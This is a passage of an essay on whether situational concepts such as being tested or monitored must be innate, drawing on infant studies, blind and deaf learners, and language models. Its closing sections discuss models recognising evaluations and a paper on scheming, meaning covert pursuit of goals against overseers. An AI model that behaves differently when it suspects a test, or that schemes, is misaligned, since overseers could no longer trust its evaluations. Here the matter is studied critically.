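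Spelke wants to keep the stock of innate concepts small because a learner with more concepts has more combinations to consider, a problem she calls the curse of a compositional mind. Six concepts give 15 pairs, for example, and a hundred give 4,950. Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have vastly more concepts than infants and still learn well. They add that a learner with only sensory concepts can also try endless combinations without finding the right one. Their reply seems right but limited. The number of possible combinations matters less than whether something steers the learner towards useful ones, and both sides agree that innate structure could do that.

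### The poverty of the stimulus

A toddler sees her mother reach for a teddy bear on the left and leave a ball on the right. The mother may want the bear, or she may want whatever is on the left. As Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out, choosing one object over another is also ambiguous between approaching the first and avoiding the second, so perhaps she dislikes the ball. Examples like this support an argument that Noam Chomsky made famous for grammar, the *poverty of the stimulus*. Applied to concepts, it runs roughly as follows:

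1. What a child observes fits the concept she ends up with, but it also fits many others.
2. A learner with only sensory features and general-purpose learning has no reason to prefer one of these over the rest.
3. Children nevertheless settle on the same concept, and often do so early.
4. So something in the child favours that concept from the start.

Concepts of mental states seem especially hard to learn. The psychologist Lila Gleitman noted that people say "Kim thinks that it is raining", "Kim wonders if it is raining" and "Kim wants it to rain" in much the same circumstances. A child can see Kim and the weather but not the difference between thinking, wondering and wanting.

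Alison Gopnik and other defenders of *rational constructivism* dispute the second premise. They think children learn somewhat as scientists do, by using evidence to adjust the probabilities of rival hypotheses. Suppose a mother reaches for toys while her child watches, and the child considers "she wants the bear" and "she wants the thing on the left" equally likely. Six reaches to a bear on the left leave the odds even, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. Then the toys change places and the mother reaches right, for the bear. If this reach had a probability of 0.9 under the bear hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favor of the bear hypothesis. A second such reach makes them 81 to 1. Toys often move around in an ordinary home, so the evidence about goals is richer than the single reach suggests.

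But the calculation starts from two hypotheses that already contain the concept WANT. Gopnik accepts that children have innate "starting theories", so she is not an extreme empiricist. She differs from Spelke mainly in thinking that experience soon overwrites these theories, whereas core knowledge is supposed to last for life. Cain observes that it is still unclear what the starting theories contain. A stricter empiricist can try to do without WANT by saying that the child learns only where hands tend to end up. That would be enough to predict the reach for the bear, so telling the two accounts apart requires experiments in which a habit of movement and a goal lead to different predictions.

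Nativists also argue from evolution. Learning takes time and can be dangerous, so natural selection might well have built in knowledge that our ancestors always needed. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, following Locke, replies that a theory with one source of concepts is simpler than a theory with two. Cain doubts that the one-source theory is simpler, because it would make the brain very unlike the rest of the body, which has many specialised organs. These arguments are too general to establish that AGENT or GOAL in particular is innate.

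### Infants' expectations about goals

The best-known experiment on infants and goals is by Amanda Woodward (1998). Infants repeatedly watched a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Then the toys swapped places. In some trials the person reached to the old place for the other toy, and in others she reached to the new place for the same toy. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the toy had changed than when the place had. They had apparently noticed which toy the person was reaching for and paid less attention to how her arm moved.

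In Woodward's controls, nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy, and neither did six-month-olds when the object had finger-like digits and grasped it. Five-month-olds who watched a person showed the effect more weakly. In a later review, Woodward argues that neither repeated contact between an agent and an object nor the way a reach draws attention to the object readily explains the results.

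Experiments by György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, which Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review, distinguish more clearly between tracking goals and tracking familiar movements. Infants aged six to twelve months watched an agent go around or over an obstacle to reach a target. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the agent took the old detour than when it went straight to the target, although they had seen the detour many times and the straight path was new. A learner that only tracked familiar movements should look longer at the straight path.

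Spelke and her colleagues found something similar in three-month-olds. In their videos, a hand reached over a barrier to an object, which lit up when the hand touched it. With the barrier gone, infants looked longer at the same roundabout reach. They did not do so if the object had lit up before the hand touched it, so it seemed to matter that the person had caused the change.

Unlike older infants, three-month-olds do not expect people to reach for particular objects rather than places, though Spelke reports that they quickly learn an actor's specific goal when they get suitable evidence. Infants have more trouble with actions that serve a further end. Woo (2023) reports in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that if someone opens a box with a toy in it, toddlers and older infants infer that she wants the toy, but younger infants do not.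 Infants' own behaviour changes in parallel. When a toy sits out of reach on a blanket, young infants do not pull the blanket to get it, even if they are strong enough.

An empiricist can read this as evidence that infants learn about goals by acting, so that a baby who has opened boxes to get at toys knows why other people open them. But three-month-olds expect a reach to be efficient before they can reach for objects themselves, so their own reaching can't be the only source of that expectation. Most plausibly, infants learn which goals hand movements usually have, and the more general expectation that movements have goals comes earlier. It is harder to say whether that general expectation is innate, because a three-month-old has already spent hundreds of waking hours around people who act on purpose.

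A more modest interpretation is that infants connect an action with its outcome and the obstacles in the way, without thinking about the agent's mind. Gergely and Csibra call this a teleological understanding of action. It would not be enough for the concept BEING TESTED, because an examiner's purpose is to learn something, and the candidate usually can't see that outcome.

### Newborns and direct gaze

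The nearest thing to the concept BEING WATCHED in early infancy is a response to eyes. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth*, Farroni, Csibra and colleagues (2002) showed babies two to five days old a face looking straight at them and a face with its eyes turned aside. The babies looked at the face with the direct gaze for 106.8 seconds and the other for 63.7 seconds. All but two looked longer at the direct gaze.

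The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposed that people have an innate mechanism for detecting the direction of eyes. Farroni and her co-workers favoured a simpler explanation, that newborns may have a crude template for faces that responds to dark, high-contrast patches where the eyes and mouth should be. When someone looks straight ahead, the dark iris sits in the middle of the eye with white on both sides, which fits the template better than an iris in the corner. The preference for a direct gaze also appears with schematic drawings of faces, so it doesn't depend on anyone actually watching.

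Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues (2020), in *Premises of social cognition*, tried to rule out the contrast explanation. They showed 32 newborns (mean age 47 hours) a 75-second video of a woman talking. For half of them she looked into the camera, and for the other half she looked slightly above it, as if at something far away. The white on each side of the iris was the same in both videos. The babies watched for an average of 58.6 seconds when the woman looked at them and 33.1 seconds when she looked over their heads. When they were then shown photographs of her and a stranger, 12 of the 16 babies in the direct-gaze group looked longer at the woman from the video, compared with six of 16 in the other group.

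The difference in watching time is large and counts against left-right symmetry as the explanation. But eyes that look upwards can show more white under the iris, and the measurements of white covered only the left and right sides. The photograph test is less convincing because the groups were small and the babies in the direct-gaze group had looked at the woman for longer, which may be why they recognised her. Farroni (2011), in *Direct gaze may modulate face recognition in newborns*, found that direct gaze helped newborns to recognise only certain faces.

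The preference also seems short-lived. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* (Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2021) used photographs and patterns that the team had earlier shown to newborns. The team reports that newborns without a family history of autism had preferred the direct gaze, which agrees with Farroni's result. At four months, infants without that history had no preference. They may have become bored with still photographs, or more interested in what averted eyes are looking at. Either way, the newborn response is not simply an early version of the adult's sense of being watched. Spelke herself notes that newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep.

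Even if babies are sensitive to gaze in their first week, this might not be innate, because a two-day-old has already seen faces up close, often looking at her. In *The perception of facial expressions in newborns*, Farroni, Menon and colleagues (2007) found that newborns looked longer at happy faces than at fearful ones. They similarly raise the possibility that the babies did so because they had mostly seen happy faces.

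The evidence is much better where researchers can control experience. Spelke describes Eleanor Gibson's experiments with a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one, covered by glass, on the other. Rats reared in total darkness avoided the deep side the first time they saw it, so they could not have learned to do this from seeing other drops. Researchers cannot raise a baby without people to test whether she would still expect actions to have goals, so the claim that AGENT is innate depends on the age at which infants succeed and on comparisons with other animals.

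### What infants take others to see

A person who reaches for the bear shows a preference only if she could also see the ball. Spelke cites an experiment in which three-month-olds seemed to expect an agent's actions to depend on what it perceives. Other abilities appear much later. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants* describes a study in which an actor looked at one of two objects and then grasped it. Infants of 12 and 14 months used her gaze to predict which object she would take, but eight-month-olds did not. *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze* (Beier and Spelke, 2012) found that when two people talk and then change sides, ten-month-olds expect them to turn so that they still face each other, but younger infants do not.

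Children take longer still to show that they understand false beliefs. In the standard test, a puppet puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and another puppet moves the marble to a box. Asked where the first puppet will look for it, most children under four say the box. But the psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues report that 15-month-olds pass tests that don't require an answer in words. In one of their later studies, toddlers aged two and a half heard a story about a girl called Emily whose apple someone had moved while she was away. They looked more at a picture of her searching where she had left it.

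Baillargeon thinks that the standard test overloads younger children by requiring them to understand a question and suppress what they know about the marble. If so, they may understand other minds before they can pass the test, which would help the nativist by leaving less time for learning. However, some laboratories have had trouble reproducing the early successes. The psychologist Henry Wellman points out that experience also affects when children come to understand other minds. Children without siblings tend to do so later than children with siblings, as do many deaf children whose parents can hear. Cain replies that these children may lack knowledge of local customs and of particular people, which no nativist considers innate. That is possible, but this reply makes the nativist theory harder to test.

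This dispute matters for situational concepts because many tests work only if the person being tested lacks information the examiner has. Someone who can't represent two people as knowing different things could recognise an exam hall but wouldn't understand why a camera was hidden.

### What moderate nativism predicts for a language model

By Margolis and Laurence's definition, an ordinary language model is an empiricist learner, because nothing in its acquisition base is specific to agents or goals. Engineers designed the network, but that doesn't support nativism, because almost all empiricists accept a good deal of innate general-purpose machinery, as *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* points out.

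If a learner needs AGENT, GOAL and PERCEPTION to build BEING TESTED, three things could happen to a model without them. First, it could fail to build the concept and be unable to say anything sensible about tests beyond repeating sentences it has read. This is hard to maintain about current systems, given Sonnet 4.5's apt remark to the simulated user.

A language model could also learn a brittle substitute for the concept of a test, made of words and formats that usually accompany tests. Suppose a man with a clipboard is counting chairs in a restaurant for a furniture company, while a woman who looks like an ordinary customer has been hired by the owner to judge the service. A learner that relies on clipboards would think the man is testing the waiters, while one that understands purposes would pick the woman as soon as it learned who had hired her. This is like swapping the toys in Woodward's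 experiment, because the usual signs of a test now point to the wrong person.

The model could also succeed because something else replaces the innate concepts, most obviously the training text, which was written by people who already had them. Nativists who accept this can accommodate any result, so they need to predict in advance what difference the substitute makes. Researchers could train one model on text with most descriptions of people's purposes removed, and another on text with the same amount of other material removed. If purposes are essential building blocks, the first model should be much worse at telling tests from other cases. They could also train a network on simple simulated agents before training it on text. A nativist should expect this network to need fewer documents about exams and audits to reach the same level as one without that training, or in Rule and Piantadosi's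 terms, to have less information left to extract.

A model that passed the restaurant test would refute the claim that no learner can acquire such concepts without innate ones, provided nobody had built them into the model some other way. Passing the test would not show that children learn these concepts the same way, because a child has far less language to learn from than a model.

Spelke's theory also suggests a more specific prediction. A baby who meets another person's eyes experiences being looked at before she knows any words for watching. A model that learns from text has nothing comparable, and reads about both watchers and the watched in descriptions of other people. If the social system allows a baby to represent herself as the one being watched, models should learn what monitoring and testing are well before they apply those concepts to themselves, and might never do so without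 further training.

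## The case that predicting text can build situational concepts

Empiricists about language models think the training objective can explain much of what nativists explain with innate concepts. To predict text well, a model has to keep track of facts that affect which words come next, even when the text never mentions them. Statisticians call such a fact a *hidden variable*. For example, if a firm in a novel secretly tests a job applicant, the test affects what the characters say long before anyone mentions it, so a reader who suspects a test will guess the next line better.

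### How a hidden fact lowers the loss

Suppose that a collection of stories contains 1,000 scenes, of which 100 are tests (the numbers are invented). The phrase "your answers will be scored" occurs in 60 of the tests and in 18 of the other 900 scenes. So 60 of the 78 scenes with the phrase are tests, and reading it raises the probability that a scene is a test from 10 per cent to about 77 per cent.

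Later in such a scene, the text reaches the words "she wrote down the". The next word is "score" with probability 0.2 in tests and 0.01 elsewhere. A model that ignores the earlier phrase gives "score" a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029. A model that uses the phrase gives it 0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.01, or about 0.156. If the next word is "score", the loss is 3.54 for the first model and 1.86 for the second.

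The second model does slightly worse when some other word comes next, because it gives those words less probability. Its loss is 1.68 lower in about 16 per cent of cases and 0.14 higher in the rest, which averages to about 0.14 lower per scene with the phrase. Training therefore pushes the weights towards treating tests and other scenes differently.

But a model could get this saving without anything worth calling a concept, by learning only that "score" is more likely after "your answers will be scored". With 50 phrases that suggest a test and 50 words that become more likely in one, it would have to learn 2,500 such direct links. If every phrase instead feeds into one internal state, and that state affects every word, 100 links are enough. The shared state can also combine evidence from several phrases. If "phones off, please" is three times as common in tests as elsewhere, and otherwise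 unrelated to "your answers will be scored", adding it raises the odds of a test from 10:3 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 per cent, and changes all 50 predictions at once.

Such a state would be useful, but the network might instead develop separate states for school exams, job interviews and audits, or one for formal settings in general. A state that tracks purpose has an advantage over these mainly where the usual signs mislead, as when a restaurant guest in a story turns out to be an inspector. Such stories are probably a small share of the training text, so it is hard to say how much they shape the network. Even a state that tracked purpose perfectly would concern a character in a document, not the model itself.

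A language model trained to predict tokens can still represent other things, because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Evolution, for example, favours whatever helps animals reproduce, and it has produced eyes that see. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common objection that a model only predicts tokens and so can't represent anything else.

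In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue more generally that a learner might work back from text to the human concepts behind it, because those concepts generated the text. People can similarly work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Piantadosi and Hill also cite mathematical results on reconstructing a system with many dimensions from a record of only one. For example, a record of a swing's position over time is enough to calculate its speed. These results apply to systems that follow fixed laws, which writers don't, and Piantadosi and Hill mainly use them to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text.

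One striking example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein's parts correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. The ions had affected the protein shapes in that data, much as a secret test in a novel affects the characters' dialogue.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Even if a network develops a state that tracks tests, that alone doesn't explain why the state would be *about* tests. Piantadosi and Hill rely on *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. They illustrate it with postage stamps. A country could make its stamps out of glass, make them too small to see, or track them entirely online, and they would still be stamps because people pay for them to have letters delivered. When credit cards appeared,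 people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card, because the change in the role of PAYMENT also changed the role of STAMP.

BEING TESTED seems well suited to this treatment. A driving test, an audition and a restaurant inspection look nothing alike, but they support many of the same inferences. The person being tested can do well or badly, and usually cares which. Leaking the questions spoils the test, and someone who doesn't know about it may behave differently from someone who does. A model that draws these conclusions about a kind of test it has never read about has acquired a good part of the concept's role.

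The theory also offers a way around Fodor's circle, in which a learner needs a concept in order to learn it. A physics student learns the three terms in *force = mass × acceleration* together, with none coming first. A learner could acquire TEST, EXAMINER, RESULT and PASS as a group in the same way. Piantadosi and Hill describe how this might work for logic. A symbol means AND if combining it with TRUE and TRUE gives TRUE, and combining it with any other pair of truth values gives FALSE. A network could start with meaningless states and adjust them until they interact in this pattern. It would then have the concept AND without ever having formed the hypothesis that a symbol means AND.

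The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists conceptual role as one of three replies to scepticism about meaning in language models, but the theory has well-known problems. One is deciding which relations between concepts determine what a concept is. If all of them do, then two teachers who disagree about whether a surprise quiz can be fair have different concepts of a test. If only some do, a defender of the theory has to identify the essential ones, which looks much like the search for definitions that went badly with "paint". Fodor pressed this objection for much of his career. A defender can reply that people share concepts to a degree, which seems right, but then the question of whether a model has the concept BEING TESTED may not have a yes-or-no answer either.

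Relations among words must also connect to the world somewhere. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, which puts the rules of inference first, requires some interaction with the world, such as saying "this is a cat" when there is a cat. Sceptics argue that models can't learn meaning from text alone because they lack this interaction. Piantadosi and Hill answer that reference is an optional part of a concept's role and matters more for some concepts than others.

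Piantadosi and Hill also conceded in 2022 that language models still lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words. That gap is a minor problem for POSTAGE STAMP but a serious one for BEING TESTED, because whether something is a test depends largely on somebody's goal. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the concession may be out of date. Piantadosi and Hill's theory raises a more lasting difficulty. It holds that neither the training data nor the objective determines what a system means, and that researchers have to examine how the system's internal states relate to one another. By that standard, the argument from prediction loss cannot establish that any particular model has the concept.

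### What blind people know about seeing

There is some evidence that people can learn from language what their senses don't provide. Several British empiricists, however, thought that people born blind must have very different concepts from the sighted. Educational psychologists later called blind people's use of visual words "verbalisms" because they thought the words were empty of meaning.

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, studied how a blind three-year-old girl and four blindfolded sighted children understood the word "look". When the experimenters told the children to look at a table, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When they told her to touch it, she only tapped or banged it. She could also follow the instruction "touch the table but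 don't look at it", and explored the surface once they said she could look. For her, "look" meant something like exploring with the sense she mainly relied on. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the experiments with a blind three-year-old boy, who also associated the word with touch.

The girl also understood that other people's seeing works differently from hers, which matters more for BEING MONITORED. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show the back of her trousers, and she hid things from her mother by putting her own body in the way. So before she was four, she knew that people see from a distance, along a line and only if nothing is in between, which is most of what anyone needs to know to hide from a camera.

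Landau and Gleitman also looked for the source of this knowledge in 15 hours of videotape of the girl with her mother. The mother said "look" and "see" when an object was within the child's reach, but she also used "play", "put" and most other common verbs that way. Her sentence patterns were more informative. Among the common verbs, only "look" and "see" came with whole clauses, as in "Let's see if Granny's home". Together, the sentence patterns and the objects within reach were enough to distinguish all the common verbs from one another.

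The girl had both the sentence patterns and the objects, while a language model gets only the patterns, though in enormous quantities. Her case therefore shows that language can fill a large gap in experience, but not that it can replace experience.

Blind adults know much more. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people who were blind from birth and 22 sighted people to each rate how similar about 2,000 pairs of verbs are in meaning. The two groups' ratings were indistinguishable for verbs of seeing and light. Blind people distinguished a brief "peek" from a long "stare", and a strong "blaze" from a weak "glow". Other work suggests that they can also use such knowledge to think about minds. In *Thinking about seeing*, Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014) report that in both blind and sighted adults, the brain regions used to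 think about others' thoughts encode how someone came to know something.

Similarity ratings measure relations between words, though, so they are the kind of test on which a learner from language should do best. Even here language has limits. Some blind adults reproduce the standard colour wheel when they rate colour words, while others give quite idiosyncratic answers. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024) reports that blind people also agree less with one another about birds, with an average correlation between their ratings of 0.19, compared with 0.44 among sighted people. Presumably people rarely mention the shape of a crow's beak because anyone who can see already knows it. Tests are more like peeking than like beaks, because they have no characteristic look and people talk at length about who arranged them,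 what they were for and who failed.

### False beliefs in a new sign language

Deaf adults in Nicaragua provide evidence about people who, unlike blind children, grew up without a full language. Nicaraguan Sign Language emerged only in the 1970s, and its earliest users learned a rudimentary version with few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared them with people who had learned a richer version.

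The researchers used a picture version of the marble false-belief test that requires hardly any language. In the story, as Scientific American describes it, one boy moves a toy from under a bed while another is out of the room. Signers of the richer language were more likely to complete the story with the picture in which the other boy returns and looks under the bed. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years and found that those whose language developed also got better at the task. This makes it harder to attribute the difference between the two groups to something other than language.

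If the earliest signers had trouble with the task about a boy and a toy, they would probably also have trouble understanding a secret test, such as a customer who is really an inspector. They had lived with other people for decades, so language seems to have added something that ordinary experience did not.

Nativists can reasonably reply that all these learners already had a concept of an agent. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* warns against treating failure on the false-belief task as ignorance of other minds. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, studied deaf adults who had little or no exposure to any language and communicated with their own gestures. They could work out what another person sees, but showed limited understanding of false beliefs. Together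 with the experiments on infants' expectations about goals, this suggests that language extends a concept of agents that people have before they learn to talk or sign. Landau and Gleitman similarly concluded from their study of the blind girl that children have enough "internal wherewithal" to make up for poor input.

As with the infants, an empiricist can answer that the starting concept may come from time spent around other people. Evidence from the brain does not settle the matter. In *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, Bedny and Saxe (2012) argue against the view that development is simply hardwired, because in people born blind, brain areas that evolved for vision come to process language. Yet blind people's concepts turn out much like everyone else's, which we would expect if the concepts were innate, but also if blind and sighted people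 learned them from the same conversations.

### When a language model counts as a possibility proof

Testing whether language alone can teach the concept of an agent requires a learner that starts without that concept. A language model might qualify, though no human clearly does. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) discuss when a model's success can prove that such learning is possible, but they write about grammar, the original subject of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

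Warstadt and Bowman's method is *ablation*, which means removing something that supposedly helps a learner and checking whether it learns anyway. One could, for example, remove every sentence with three nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". If the model still identifies "live" as an error here, learners don't need such examples. Warstadt and Bowman think success is more informative than failure, because a model may fail because it has no eyes or ears and has never had a conversation. So a text-trained model that acquired the concept of a test could be strong evidence against nativism, while one that never did would be weak evidence for it.

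In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, Gabe Dupre (2026) explains three conditions a model must meet before its success counts as evidence against nativism about humans. The model must have no built-in bias towards the right answer, learn from data comparable to a child's, and end up with the same competence as people.

The first condition is easier to meet for BEING TESTED than for grammar. Engineers designed the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, to relate words that are far apart, which could favour the nested structure of human sentences. It is much harder to see how this design could favour agents and purposes. Some evidence also suggests that the bias towards human grammar is weak. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models often learn languages no child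 could acquire, such as reversed ones, as easily as real ones, though other experiments found that models do prefer human-like languages. Researchers could adapt these experiments by writing stories in which a scene counts as a "test" if it takes place on a Tuesday. If an untrained network learned this rule as easily as the ordinary meaning of "test", it would have no noticeable bias towards purposes.

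Current models clearly fail the condition on data. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that children hear between tens of millions and a hundred million words before puberty, while GPT-3 was trained on about 200 billion. At ten million words a year, a child would need 20,000 years to hear that many, and more than 400,000 years to hear the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, counting each token as three quarters of a word. Models trained on much less text do better than one might expect. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10 to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech in the sets up to 50 million. They tested four rules of grammar for which children supposedly get too little evidence, including the one that makes "Will the man who did read the book leave?" a proper question.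 Networks trained on ten million words did better than chance, but the networks improved more slowly than children do as they got more text.

For situational concepts, how much the training text reveals about tests matters more than its word count, which is a rough guide at best. The web contains far more exam advice, audit reports and papers on AI evaluation than anyone could read. A fairer experiment would take about as much text as a child encounters, remove every passage in which somebody says that a situation is a test, and check whether a model trained on the rest can still identify undeclared tests in new stories.

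The condition on competence is hard to check even for grammar, because nativist arguments concern what people know, and a model could produce the same sentences from different knowledge. Dupre doubts that models learn human-like grammars, because their training text reflects many things besides grammar, including what writers believed and wanted to achieve. This worry is weaker for BEING TESTED, since beliefs and aims are what the model would have to pick up. But the standard for comparison is less settled, because people agree less about what counts as a test than English speakers do about which sentences are grammatical. They may well disagree, for example, about whether a website that shows two versions of a page to different visitors is testing the visitors. A model could also describe tests as well as people do but be worse at recognising one.

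How much these failures matter depends on which nativist claim is at issue. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls language models "at least an empiricist existence proof" for syntax, meaning they show that a statistical learner can find the rules without innate grammar. Similarly, a model that acquired BEING TESTED without an innate AGENT would refute the claim that no learner can do so, however much data it needed. To refute the claim that *children* need an innate AGENT, the model would have to learn the concept from the evidence a child gets. Even this would not prove that children lack an innate AGENT, as Warstadt and Bowman point out, because evolution can build in something that children could also have learned.

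### Concepts that come from the writers

The strongest objection to using language models in this debate is that the people who wrote the training text already had the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill rely on this when they say that human concepts generated the text. The moon's positions contain no theory of gravity, so anyone who derives one from them has worked it out without help. A library, by contrast, contains thousands of explanations of what tests are, written by people who already distinguished tests from other things. A model that learns from these explanations shows that one mind can pass the concept on to another system, but not how anyone could have acquired it in the first place.

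This is right, but it doesn't help radical nativists much. If BEING TESTED is primitive and a network that started with random weights can acquire it from text, Fodor's 1981 view is false. To defend that view, a radical nativist would have to say either that the network has no such concept, or that the concept is a compound and the network's primitives came from somewhere else.

Moderate nativists can accept transmission more easily. Their argument is about a child who sees only a reaching hand, whereas a model can read "she reached for the bear because she wanted it", so the model's success has little bearing on how the child acquires the concept of a goal. They can add that the first people to think about goals had no books, so either evolution or experience without language must have produced the concept.

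The objection would be weaker if networks could also find hidden facts that no writer had in mind. AlphaFold's zinc ions suggest that this is possible, since nobody labelled them in its training data. The same could happen with text. Suppose a forum's owners secretly scored new members during their first week and removed those who did badly. The remaining posts would show a pattern that none of the members could have described. If a model trained on the forum developed a state that tracked the secret scoring, it could not have learned this from the writers' concept of the scoring, because they had none. It might still have used their general concept of a test to make sense of the pattern, so a strict experiment would need training text with discussion of tests removed.

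A concept learned from other people is still a concept, and most people learn what an audit is by being told. Transmission is therefore much less of a problem for whether language models can acquire situational concepts from text at all, but it does affect which concepts they get. Most writers have described tests from the point of view of human candidates, who take the exam once, worry about it beforehand and remember it afterwards. A model may answer the same question a thousand times in parallel and remember none of the attempts. If it learned BEING TESTED from stories about people, it would have to extend the concept considerably to fit its own case.

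## The objection that text gives words without concepts

Some sceptics deny that models learn any concepts from text. Others leave that question open but argue that the experiments are too weak to support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have their own meaning, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese will find each string of characters explained by more strings. She may learn which strings go together, but she never learns what any of them stands for.

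An English dictionary might define "monitored" as "watched over a period of time", "watched" as "looked at attentively", and so on. A model that has learned all these links can place "monitored" close to "watched" and far from "baked". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* argues that such patterns can show that two words are similar in meaning, but not what either word means.

Harnad thought sensory experience could solve the problem by grounding a few elementary symbols through *iconic* representations, which preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, and *categorical* ones, which pick out the features that members of a category share. A learner could then form all other symbols by combining the elementary ones, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* explains. So a person who has never been monitored can still understand the word "monitored", because she has seen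 people look at things. A text-trained model has never seen or heard anything, so it lacks even the elementary grounded symbols it would need to form others. The objection persists in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), which holds that a system does not represent what its symbols mean if its representations are linked only to one another, by statistical association.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) doubt that sensory input solves the grounding problem. Linking a word to a visual image links one internal representation to another, which doesn't explain why the image is *of* anything. They imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people saw, heard and did. It would have many sensory representations, but like a language model it would have had access only to recordings. If they are right, giving a model a camera would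 not be enough to ground its words.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They call the marks and sounds of language *form*, and define meaning as the relation between a form and the *communicative intent* that a speaker uses it to convey. The intent concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. The model's training data contain forms but not intents, so in their view more data of the same kind will not help.

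"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the objection with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends something B used to say in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help her.

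Now suppose A asks whether anyone could be monitoring the cable. B used to answer such worries with "Who would bother?", so the octopus sends that. The reply fits the conversation, but the octopus has been monitoring the cable for months. It has the relevant experience and lacks only the connection between that experience and the word "monitoring". On Bender and Koller's view, reading more messages would never supply that connection. A language model that has only predicted text also lacks the experience.

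Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than people sometimes assume. They say that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run them, because its training data would not include the programs' outputs. But they concede that real collections of code include unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. A learner equipped to recognise these tests could get some meaning from them. They also exempt training on tasks that go beyond predicting text, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The argument therefore applies to pretraining, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a chatbot after post-training.

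The prediction about catapults has not held up. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. They therefore discuss a version of the story in which the octopus never makes a mistake and A never notices the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it, but this version does not predict that a model will fail at anything.

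### The lesson of the signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, raises a different kind of doubt. It argues that researchers are repeating mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to teach apes sign language. The paper is mainly about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. It does not claim that models are incapable of scheming.

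The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". She may have invented a compound, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in front of her. Nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, eventually recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's 16-sign sequences consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

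Like "water bird", Sonnet 4.5's "I think you're testing me" could have a simpler explanation, which is that the model is reacting to inconsistency. To find out, one would need to know how often it says this to real users who keep changing their minds. If it says it to them as often as it does in tests, the remark is evidence of sensitivity to inconsistency but little evidence that the model has a concept of testing.

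Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing such results in mentalistic language. Their example is *Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, in which models read transcripts and distinguished evaluations from ordinary conversations better than chance. They argue that a network can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. By this argument, the experiment is evidence that models can recognize evaluations, but not that they apply the concept to their own situation.

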